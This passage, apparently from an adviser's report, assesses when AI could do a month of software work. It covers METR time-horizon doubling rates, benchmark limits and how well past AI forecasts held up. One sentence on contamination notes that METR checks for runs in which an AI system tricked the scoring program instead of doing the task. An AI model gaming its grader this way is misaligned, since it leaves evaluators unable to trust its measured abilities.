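Official projections did much worse. The International Energy Agency's annual outlooks repeatedly expected new solar installations to level off, but they kept growing. In *Empirically Grounded Technology Forecasts and the Energy Transition* (2022), Way, Ives and colleagues collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020, all from the large models that inform climate policy. The projected fall averaged 2.6% a year, and none exceeded 6%. The actual fall was 15% a year. Over a decade, 2.6% a year leaves 77% of the original cost, while 15% leaves 20%. Many of these models also assumed a minimum cost for solar power, and actual costs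 fell below it. These projections were a case of dismissal and not just bad luck, because a forecaster who simply extended the long-run trend would have come much closer.

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Expert Elicitation and Model-Based Probabilistic Technology Cost Forecasts for the Energy Transition*, compared experts' earlier estimates for six energy technologies with forecasts from Moore's and Wright's laws, testing both against actual costs in 2019. The trend-based forecasts were closer overall, although almost all the forecasts underestimated progress. For 2030, the experts generally gave narrower ranges than the trend models, even though their record gave them less reason for confidence.

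Nuclear power, by contrast, became more expensive. Its cost per unit of electricity in the United States roughly doubled or tripled over the decades in Farmer and Lafond's data, and for decades forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three. An adviser who assumed that every new technology becomes cheaper with practice would have been badly wrong. The price of coal has fluctuated for 150 years with no long-term trend.

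Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies. Before testing their method, they removed the 13 whose costs had not fallen significantly, including nuclear power, because they were studying technologies that improve. Their error margins therefore suit a technology that keeps improving, but are too narrow for one that might not. In 1960 nobody could have known for certain that solar power would pass this filter and nuclear power would fail it.

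### METR's time horizon

AI systems have no price per unit of ability, so researchers need another measure to plot. METR, a non-profit group in Berkeley, California, proposed the length of the tasks a system can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a system's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to do tasks that the system completes with a 50% success rate.

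METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays experienced professionals to do more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, it takes an average of the successful attempts as the task's length. The AI system then tries each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. One way to write this curve is

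P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon (the value of t at which the chance of success is one half), and k measures how steeply success declines as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/k), so if k is 1, a system with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has an 80% horizon of 4 hours.

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not, as people often assume, how long an AI system can work without a break. The systems usually finish several times faster than a person would. A 50% success rate is an average over tasks of that length, and a system's chance of success on a particular task may be much higher or lower. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.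 A system that meets the example claim's "four times in five" might therefore do four kinds of project reliably and never manage the fifth.

### The dates for the example claim

In May 2026 METR put the 80% horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, at 3 hours 6 minutes. The example claim requires a horizon of 167 hours, 54 times as long, by the end of 2028. That is about 5.75 doublings (log₂ 54) in just under 32 months, or one about every 5.5 months.

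Published estimates of the doubling time fall on both sides of that figure. METR (2026) revised its measurements in January using a larger set of tasks and estimated a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated about four months, and the longer record since 2019 gives 207 days (about seven months).

| Doubling time | Basis | 80% horizon at end of June 2027 | Reaches 167 hours |
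|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 50% horizon, since 2024 | 80 hours | October 2027 |
| 4 months | 80% horizon, recent models | 34 hours | April 2028 |
| 5.5 months | Needed to meet the deadline | 17 hours | End of 2028 |
| 207 days | 50% horizon, since 2019 | 13 hours | August 2029 |

The table applies the 89-day and 207-day rates, which come from the 50% horizon, to an 80% starting point. This is reasonable because METR has found the two trends very similar. However, the 80% horizon would lag behind if a system learned to complete longer tasks occasionally before it could complete them reliably.

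The minister can use the June 2027 column as an early check. A reading of 80 hours would put the capability half well ahead of schedule. Current measurements are too imprecise to distinguish a reading of 13 hours from one of 17, although one path misses the deadline by eight months and the other meets it.

A newer reading should replace the one from May if the test contains enough tasks close in length to the new horizon. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, is METR's latest update. If the new horizon is H hours, log₂(167/H) doublings remain. For example, a reading of 12 hours in November 2026 would leave 3.8 doublings in 25 months, so the horizon would need to double only every 6.7 months.

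### Where the trend starts

Using a doubling time of 89 days instead of 207 moves the forecast 22 months earlier, and the difference between the two figures comes mostly from the year in which the trend starts. In August 2025 the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically. Fitting the trend only to recent years therefore gives an earlier date, so forecasters can choose a starting year that produces the date they want.

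A trend fitted to a short record shows a real change sooner, but the record contains few models, so one unusual measurement can change the slope. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6. METR estimated its 50% horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. That interval spans 3.7 doublings, or about 15 months of progress at four months per doubling. Lee concluded in April that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

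In Farmer and Lafond's formula, when the forecast horizon (τ) is longer than the period used to estimate the trend (m), uncertainty about the trend adds more to the error than all the new shocks combined. This applies to a forecast to 2028, because the fast trend had lasted about 28 months by May 2026 and the forecast reaches 32 months ahead.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* independently found some acceleration in three measures of AI ability, mostly concerned with programming and mathematics. Companies have concentrated on these fields, partly because a computer can check the answers. This finding is a reason to prefer the faster rates for the software half of the example claim, but not for AI in general. The adviser should choose a starting year for a reason unrelated to the date it produces, and show the minister what dates other starting years would give.

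### Growth that slows or speeds up

Many technologies follow an S-curve, in which growth looks exponential at first, then slows and stops at a ceiling. METR doesn't fit an S-curve to its data because it has seen no sign of slowing, and because tiny differences in the early measurements would produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

An S-curve gives little early warning of its ceiling. On a logistic curve with ceiling L, the growth rate at height h is (1 − h/L) times the original rate. Suppose the 80% horizon originally doubled every four months and will never exceed 40 hours. At 3.1 hours it would still be growing at 92% of the original rate, so its doubling time would be only about ten days longer. No current measurement could detect that change, yet the horizon would never reach 167 hours. A straight line so far is therefore weak evidence against a ceiling, although it isn't evidence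 for one either.

Growth also slows when the inputs behind it can't keep growing. Much of the recent progress in coding came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a scoring program rewards its successes. A company that has raised the share of its computing power used for this from 5% to 40% has doubled it three times and can double it only once more, to 80%. After that, it has to buy more computers. Spending that triples every year grows 81-fold in four years, which few investors could finance for long. An adviser can ask which inputs have driven a trend and how many more times each can double before the deadline.

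Progress could also speed up if AI systems help build better ones. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying this. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), they concluded that AI development there was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of AI. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

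Outsiders therefore can't check the factor of two. An adviser who accepts it should be careful not to count it twice, because the doubling time has already shortened from about seven months to three or four, and help from AI may be part of the reason. The adviser would need evidence of a further speed-up to halve it again.

### Too few long tasks

Measuring performance on 167-hour tasks requires a test with tasks of that length. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that the tasks behind its original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less. In May, METR added a warning to its chart that readings above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. When a system succeeds at nearly every task in a test, its horizon is beyond the test's range, and the fitted curve can't show how far.

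Marcus pointed out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that this problem is less serious at 80% success, where the horizon was still well within the range of the existing tasks. That makes 3 hours 6 minutes a sounder starting point than any figure around 16 hours. But if the 80% horizon doubled every four months, it would also pass 16 hours around February 2027, with more than three of the 5.75 doublings still to go.

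Longer tests are expensive, mainly because testers have to time people doing them. Twenty tasks of 167 hours, each done by three professionals, would take about 10,000 hours, or five years of one person's working time. Testers can instead ask experts to estimate the times, as METR does for some of its tasks, but that makes the scale less certain for the long tasks on which the forecast depends.

Even the existing times are uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for failed human attempts and for tasks that few or no people had completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less stable, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. That is 1.2 doublings, so for the example claim to hold, the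 horizon might have to double every 4.6 months or only every seven. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could also distort the doubling time.

### Test tasks and paid work

METR's tasks are more clearly defined than most jobs. Each is self-contained, and a program can usually check the answer. METR likens its human times to those of a new employee or freelancer, because someone who already knows a project would often finish sooner. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin lists other differences that METR acknowledges, such as that the tasks involve no coordination with other people and that mistakes rarely have serious consequences. He also criticises METR for timing a small, unrepresentative group of people, and concludes that the graph is almost no evidence of whether AI will replace workers.

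That conclusion is too strong for the capability half of the example claim, but records of actual work do give much lower figures than METR's test. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. In May, the best system had already reached 80% on METR's test for tasks of about three hours.

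OpenAI's figures have risen quickly, though. In March the agents completed 23% of the tasks lasting two to four hours, and by October they completed 35% of those lasting four to eight hours. The length of task they could manage at a modest 23% success rate had therefore more than doubled in seven months.

High reliability is further away. Naam calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the 80% horizon from extending METR's trend is 33 times as long as the one in OpenAI's internal data. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend implied. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months if the horizon doubles every four months. If the gap stayed the same size, that trend would reach a month of real work in December 2029 instead of April 2028.

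OpenAI's tasks are in AI research and include launching large training runs as well as writing code, so ordinary software projects may be easier. But the minister's claim is about work, and a test score could satisfy it only if the claim is read generously. The adviser should record whether the 167 hours refer to benchmark tasks or to projects that customers have chosen, because the two versions of the claim may come true more than a year apart.

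METR has begun to include tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, says the November update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, AI models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. A month of software work involves many decisions about what to build, so weak judgement could limit a system even if it writes excellent code.

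### Tests that wear out

A benchmark, or standard test, saturates when the best systems score so highly that their results can no longer be used to distinguish them. If a system scores 95%, its successors can add only five points, however much better they are. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. A forecaster who extends the trend in scores will then see a halt in progress that reflects only the test's upper limit. A time horizon has no maximum in principle, but in practice it has one unless testers keep adding longer tasks.

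Contamination has the opposite effect. If test questions or answers get into a model's training data, the model may repeat memorised answers, and its score will exaggerate how well it handles new problems. Sarma and colleagues say that researchers have documented this in widely used tests. METR keeps some tasks private, and its staff look for runs in which a system tricked the scoring program instead of doing the work. These precautions can't stop a company from training its models on very similar tasks.

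Even a clean test has no natural unit of ability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that a small increase in a benchmark score can reflect a large gain in capability, or the reverse. The time horizon has the same weakness. Going from one hour to two and from 80 hours to 160 are both one doubling, but nobody has shown they are equally difficult. If the later doublings are harder, the trend will slow even if the measurements are accurate.

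New tasks are the best way to deal with contamination, and Sarma and colleagues recommend tests that change every month. The minister could commission a similar test in which the best available system attempts twenty new software projects every six months. The results would still need a margin of error, because sixteen successes out of twenty, or 80%, is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 56% to 94%.

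## Whose forecasts of AI have held up

Extending a trend doesn't show whether it will last, so advisers usually turn to other people's forecasts. Enough forecasts about AI have now come due to compare forecasters, including AI researchers, company leaders, sceptics and superforecasters (people chosen for their high accuracy in forecasting tournaments).

### Early forecasts

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested the Maes–Garreau law on 95 predictions of when AI would arrive, drawn from a collection of 257 statements about AI's future. The law holds that people predict a wonderful technology will arrive around the last date they could still live to see it. Pattie Maes of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had noticed in 1993 that colleagues who expected to copy human minds onto computers put the date about 70 years after their own birth.

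Armstrong and Sotala found that the predicted dates for human-level AI did not cluster around the predictors' likely deaths. But over a third of the predictors put it 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they were writing. The experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts, and much like older predictions whose dates had already passed. These findings are a good reason to be wary of anyone who says human-level AI is 20 years away, but they give advisers little help in judging forecasts for the next two years.

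In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, ran a contest in which forecasters predicted AI scores on four benchmarks. The best system at the time scored 6.9% on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The median forecast was 12.7% for June 2022 and just over 50% for 2025. A Google model scored 50.3% in June 2022, about three years earlier than forecast. The forecasts were also too low for a broad test of exam questions and slightly low for recognising actions in video, but too high for classifying deliberately altered images.

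### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the first results of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had come due. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome of four AI questions.

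| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts and the superforecasters both expected less AI progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off on every AI question. Over all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. The experts expected more change than the superforecasters did, which helped them on AI but hurt them on climate technology. For example, the experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50.

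Individual forecasters in both groups easily beat educated members of the public, but they did not beat two mechanical rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that the rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median did not clearly beat extending the trend. An adviser who can consult only one expert might therefore do as well by extending the current trend, at least on questions like these.

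The tournament's organisers had also hoped to learn whose views on distant risks deserve the most trust. They found almost no correlation between accuracy on the 38 questions and beliefs about catastrophes by 2100. A superforecaster's good record on questions about the next year is therefore weak support for that person's forecast of when AGI will arrive.

### The expert panel and the survey of researchers

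The institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose median date for AGI was 2050. The panel has more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. In late 2025 its median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

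A reader of that article pointed out that the score came from only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Four earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. Ability therefore probably rose less than the jump from 14% to 33% suggests. But the question was about the score, so the forecast was still far too low.

Todd, who sits on the panel, gives 53% as the best score by the end of 2025. If that figure also comes from 15 problems, the two reports differ by three correct answers. Todd lists other panel forecasts that were too low. Most panellists expected AI's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in the spring. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but they had $100 billion by July.

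In a survey in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute found that both the experts and the superforecasters on the panel expected AI to have a larger impact than they had expected nine months earlier.

The largest apparent miss comes from AI Impacts, which ran the survey with medians of 2047 and 2116 for two versions of human-level AI. In December 2024, it asked over 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. The median answer was about 2054. By the time AI Impacts published the results in September 2026, OpenAI was claiming that an AI system had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem.

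Mathematicians have not yet validated that proof, and Todd says it could take several years. If it holds, the median will have been 28 years too late. Even then, we could not tell from the median how confident the researchers were. Someone who gave even odds of a solution by 2054 could have put the chance of one by 2026 at 5% or at 0.1%, and only the 0.1% would be a terrible forecast. Todd gave a 7% chance of such a solution by December 2027, and calls his forecast "woefully off".

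### How general the underestimate was

Todd concludes that over 18 months almost everyone expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. He says superforecasters and the public were the most mistaken, AI experts did better but still expected too little progress, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Two of his own five formal forecasts on the panel were also much too slow, while the other three are inside the ranges he gave. In August 2025, for example, he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It had reached 94% by September.

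He explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or fall back to the older rate, so his forecasts often landed halfway between the two. Progress continued at the faster rate. He also misread the early scores. On a test where scores rise exponentially, going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it as a gain of only two points.

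One large group forecast benchmark results much more accurately. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores the predictions 421 people made at the start of 2025 about where AI would stand at the end of the year.

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is the level of human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
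| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technological change as the country's top problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

These forecasters were almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. They were badly wrong about revenue, partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure. But they were not typical, because most had heard of the survey through a newsletter on AI or its posts on X, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. So the claim that almost everyone underestimated AI is too broad, although most of those who did not underestimate it on benchmarks already expected rapid progress.

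Even among the 421, those who expected such machines by 2030 forecast the benchmarks no better than those who expected them later. Epoch AI points out that someone can expect rapid gains on tests but a distant date for human-level AI if they think tests are a poor guide to useful work. An adviser therefore can't take success in forecasting benchmarks as support for an early AGI date.

Whether forecasters seem to have expected too much or too little of AI has for years depended partly on which questions they were asked. In an earlier Metaculus tournament with cash prizes, forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures, according to an analysis published by Open Philanthropy. AI Impacts' first survey, in 2016, asked 352 researchers about 32 milestones, including folding laundry and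 playing Angry Birds. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged those forecasts "just right" overall. Language milestones had arrived sooner than the researchers expected, and those in games and robotics later.

People who write forecasting questions favor benchmarks because a score settles the question, but tasks that are easy to score are also easy to train an AI system on. Ajeya Cotra, who came third among the 421, acknowledges this problem when she scores her own forecasts for 2026 in Planned Obsolescence. In January she chose five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year, and five harder ones to which she gave about a 20% chance. She therefore expected five successes (5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2).

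By mid-August AI had clearly managed two of the ten tasks in Cotra's forecast, completing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem at the 2026 mathematical olympiad. It had probably made a passable visual novel, and had arguably done publishable mathematics. Nobody had seen it organise a wedding for 100 guests. Cotra judged that AI was completing the tasks 30–50% faster than she had predicted. But she had expected five successes in twelve months, and four in seven and a half is only slightly ahead of that pace, so her probabilities look more accurate than she judged them to be.

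Many of the misses probably also share a cause. A general improvement in language models raised the scores on all four AI questions in the 2022 tournament, so the four results are not independent evidence that the experts understood AI better than the superforecasters did. If the results count as one surprise, the experts gave it only two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Treating the questions as independent and multiplying the probabilities would raise that ratio to about 65. Similarly, hundreds of underestimated benchmark scores since 2024 may come from a single mistake, which was not expecting the faster trend to last.

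While some forecasts moved earlier, the Metaculus community's median date for a first general AI system moved later during 2025, from July 2031 to November 2033, even though AI beat many expectations on tests that year. Neither date has arrived, so nobody can yet judge which forecast was more accurate.

Finally, Todd is judging a debate in which he took part. The benchmark scores he cites are easy to check, but his summary of company leaders' views is harder to check because it depends on which of their many statements he counts. An adviser can accept that superforecasters and expert panels have underestimated the speed of progress in coding and mathematics, and raise those forecasters' estimates for the software half of the example claim. The record doesn't show how much to raise them, and it gives no reason to raise the estimates for the jobs half.

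### Grading *AI 2027*

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, contains enough numerical predictions for its forecasters to compare the pace of real progress with the scenario's. If the scenario allows six months for an advance that takes nine, progress is at two thirds of the scenario's pace. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts the overall figure at about 65%. At that rate, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence, which the scenario places in 2027, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

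OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion by the end of 2025, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion. Progress on SWE-bench Verified was much slower than in the scenario, which had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score reached 74.5%.

The overall figure depends on how the forecasters averaged. They first averaged within each category, because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power and would otherwise have dominated the result. If they had counted every prediction equally, the average would have been 75% and the median 84%. They also found an error in a graph they had published with the scenario. AI's time horizon was growing at 66% of the pace shown on that graph, but at 104% of the pace on the corrected one. A strict grader would use 66%, because readers in 2025 saw the original graph.

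By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, put the pace at 70–90%. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, argued that one important measure was five months ahead of the scenario. They estimated that AI was making AI progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, starting from METR's factor of two for Anthropic and METR's guess that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

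METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. If the true figure were 1.3, AI's own contribution would be only about 1.2 times, and the argument that AI is ahead of the scenario would be much weaker. In August, even the forecasters' most aggressive model put the chance of a 1.7-times speed-up by November below 4%. Something very unlikely may have happened, but it is more likely that the model was wrong or the new estimate is too high. Lifland and colleagues mostly blame the model, and now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down.

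A pace below 100% doesn't prove that these forecasters were too early. Todd notes that the scenario described the path they thought most likely, and that their median dates were later. But the forecasters chose the scenario's events, measures and grading method themselves, so an outside grader might reach a different percentage.

### Company leaders and sceptics

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 famous predictions. Five had come due by September, and it marks four of those as missed: Hinton's prediction about radiologists and one each from the heads of Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI. It also lists two Anthropic predictions that are still open.

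| Prediction | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic: AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 at the latest | Missed |
| Elon Musk, xAI: AI smarter than any human | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI: AI agents join the workforce | 2025 | Missed |
| Amodei: a model as good as a Nobel laureate in many fields | 2026–27 | Open |
| Amodei: a model may do all of a software engineer's work | July 2026 to January 2027 | Open |

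The low score of one in five is limited evidence, because the website deliberately picks the loudest predictions and its verdicts are checked by two AI models, one of which is Grok, made by Musk's company. The one prediction it marks correct is that AI would win gold at the mathematical olympiad by 2025, which it credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. In his exchange with the researcher Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky gave this a chance of at least 16%, and Christiano about 8%. Yudkowsky's forecast was better, but neither of them said it would probably happen.

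Amodei's forecast about code shows how the size of a miss depends on wording. In March 2025 he gave a range of three to six months but did not specify whose code he meant. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding product, said that AI generated "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). By his account, the forecast came true at Anthropic about four months late. But Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that AI wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May, so Cherny was probably rounding up. Neither figure covers code written outside Anthropic.

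At Davos in January 2026, Amodei said that his Nobel-laureate forecast would not be "that far off" and that AI might be doing everything software engineers do within six to 12 months (Hindustan Times, *WEF 2026*, 2026). The 12-month deadline falls next month. In October, OpenAI's agents were still failing more than half of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks, which is a poor sign for the software forecast.

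Sceptics have mixed records too. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict AI's advance in mathematics. Todd reports that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of language models, called the forecast "pure fantasy". In October 2025 Marcus also said that the returns from giving models more data and computing power had begun to fade, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* (2026). Overall progress did not slow after that. He may still be right about the older method of training on more text, since much of the recent gain came from reinforcement learning. But judging the goal by that one approach would repeat Lighthill's mistake.

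Marcus has been right about several things. In January 2025 he predicted that companies would promote AI agents all year while the agents stayed unreliable outside narrow uses. This described 2025 fairly well and contradicted Altman. Yet a few months later *AI 2027* predicted much the same, with agents that impressed people in demonstrations, bungled ordinary tasks and struggled to find users. AI Futures Project graded this prediction as broadly accurate. Since a leading sceptic and an extreme scenario both made this forecast, its accuracy doesn't help an adviser choose between them.

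Marcus also rejected the idea that AI would surpass humans by the end of 2025, but so did nearly everyone else. Someone who predicts every year that it won't happen that year will be wrong only in the year it does. To judge sceptics fairly, an adviser needs their dates and probabilities for outcomes that are in real doubt, and few sceptics publish any.

### Using a source that has an interest

Ignoring AI companies' views would make an adviser's forecasts worse, because the companies have the best data and their recent errors have been smaller than those of many disinterested panels. It is still fair to discount what they say, since company heads have strong motives to promise AGI as soon as possible. A reader of *The case for AGI by 2030*, the article that Todd later scored, objected for this reason to its opening with their views, and said that we don't rely on tobacco companies to tell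 us whether tobacco is safe.

Advisers should first separate measurements from predictions. "AI wrote over 80% of our merged code in May" is a measurement that someone with access could check, while "All of a software engineer's work within 12 months" is a prediction. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told an interviewer that he was "basically 70 to 80% there" on AGI. His claim is neither, because there is no agreed unit for measuring AGI.

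A measurement from a company with a stake in the result still needs checking by someone else. In April 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated, on average, that AI made them four times as productive at coding. METR had tested developers in a controlled study and found that AI made them 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues say METR thinks its result is too low, because developers who expected a lot from AI were less willing to join a study that sometimes required them to work without it. The two groups also did different work with different tools. Kokotajlo settled on a factor of two, which is closer to METR's figure than to the staff's.

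A measurement that always exaggerates by the same factor gets the level wrong, but it can still show how fast something is growing. Anthropic's staff reported a speed-up of 1.25 times and, seven months later, one of 4 times, so the gain they reported grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3. If they always reported twice the true gain, the true gain would have grown from 0.125 to 1.5, which is also twelvefold.

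Twelvefold growth in seven months means doubling every two months. Because the later survey covered an unusually strong model, Lifland and colleagues lengthen this to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo uses five. The method fails if the staff's exaggeration has been growing, which is quite possible in a company where they hear more each month about how much AI helps them.

An adviser can adjust a source's predictions for how late its earlier ones came true. Todd suggests that anything company leaders promised in six months took six to 18 months, or one to three times as long. If an AI company promises in December 2026 that its system will do a month of software work within a year, an adviser using this rule would expect it between December 2027 and December 2029.

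One weakness of Todd's rule is that he looked back over only 18 months, which is too short to observe a three-year delay. A promise that never comes true also has no delay to measure. The range should therefore have a long tail on the late side. Delays also differ between people. Amodei's forecast about code was perhaps four months late by Cherny's account, while Musk's million robotaxis are more than five years overdue. An adviser who has a leader's earlier promises should use that leader's own delays.

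Sceptics have interests as well. Many have built a reputation, or sold books, by arguing that AI will disappoint. Advisers can adjust sceptics' forecasts in the same way, shortening the timelines if developments they called decades away have tended to arrive within a few years.

### Good on technology, untested on politics

A forecaster can be trustworthy on what AI will be able to do but still predict people's responses poorly. Nardo (2026) makes this argument in *Forecasting alpha is running out* about a community of forecasters that includes Nardo. The main evidence is *What 2026 Looks Like*, an essay Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

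Kokotajlo predicted that text-completion programs would become chatbots, then reason by writing notes to themselves, and then act as agents. He expected the largest training run of 2024 to use about 5×10²⁵ calculations, which was roughly right. He thought 2026 would be the age of the AI assistant. He also predicted a great surge of AI propaganda, chatbots that shifted people's political views, and an internet split into separate ideological networks. By his own account, he was wrong about propaganda and probably wrong about persuasion, and the internet hasn't split.

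*AI 2027* was wrong on a similar point. It predicted that China would bring its AI laboratories and computing power under central control by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another.

Nardo attributes the difference to method. Kokotajlo and others did well on capabilities because they extended exponential trends even when the results sounded like science fiction. Forecasters have no such trend to extend when predicting how a president will come to see AI or whether voters will blame AI companies for lost jobs. Nardo expects politics, geopolitics and the economy to shape AI's course more from now on, which would make the best technical forecasters less useful than their reputations suggest.

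This is a small sample, mostly from one forecaster, and Nardo chose which claims to list. Some of the misses also involve both technology and politics, since persuasion depends partly on what a system can do. But its results match Arb's much larger count, in which the three science-fiction writers predicted capabilities better than effects.

For the minister, Kokotajlo's record is a reason to take his dates for automated coding seriously. It is much weaker evidence about the part of the example claim about jobs, which depends on what employers, customers and governments do once the software exists.

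## From what AI can do to what it changes

The writer Richard Hanania separates the prediction that AI will improve very fast from the prediction that it will transform the world. He thinks events have clearly supported the first, which makes the lack of disruption to date more puzzling. Part of the explanation is that diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use across an economy, is often slow.

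### Between a working system and a smaller payroll

Suppose that in January 2028 a company with 100 programmers can buy a system that succeeds at 80% of software tasks that would take a programmer a month. How many programmers the company still needs a year later depends on much more than the system's ability.

Because one project in five fails, a programmer has to check all the system's work and redo the failures by hand. Suppose a project takes the programmer 167 hours alone, while briefing the system and checking its work takes 40. The average project then takes 40 + 0.2 × 167 hours, or about 73, a saving of 56%. If briefing and careful checking take 120 hours, the average rises to 153 and the saving falls to 8%. If they take 140 hours, using the system is slower than working alone.

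The system must also cost less than it saves. In the 40-hour case it saves about 94 hours, so if a programmer costs $100 an hour, the company would pay at most about $9,400 per attempt. A high price may delay adoption rather than prevent it, since computing tends to get cheaper.

The company then has to connect the system to its data and its old software without creating security holes. This can take decades where mistakes are dangerous. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) gives the example of air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the delay in replacing it is enormously costly.

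Law can permanently reduce the time AI saves. A bank is liable if faulty code loses its customers' money, so it may require an engineer to understand and approve every change, which takes time however good the code is.

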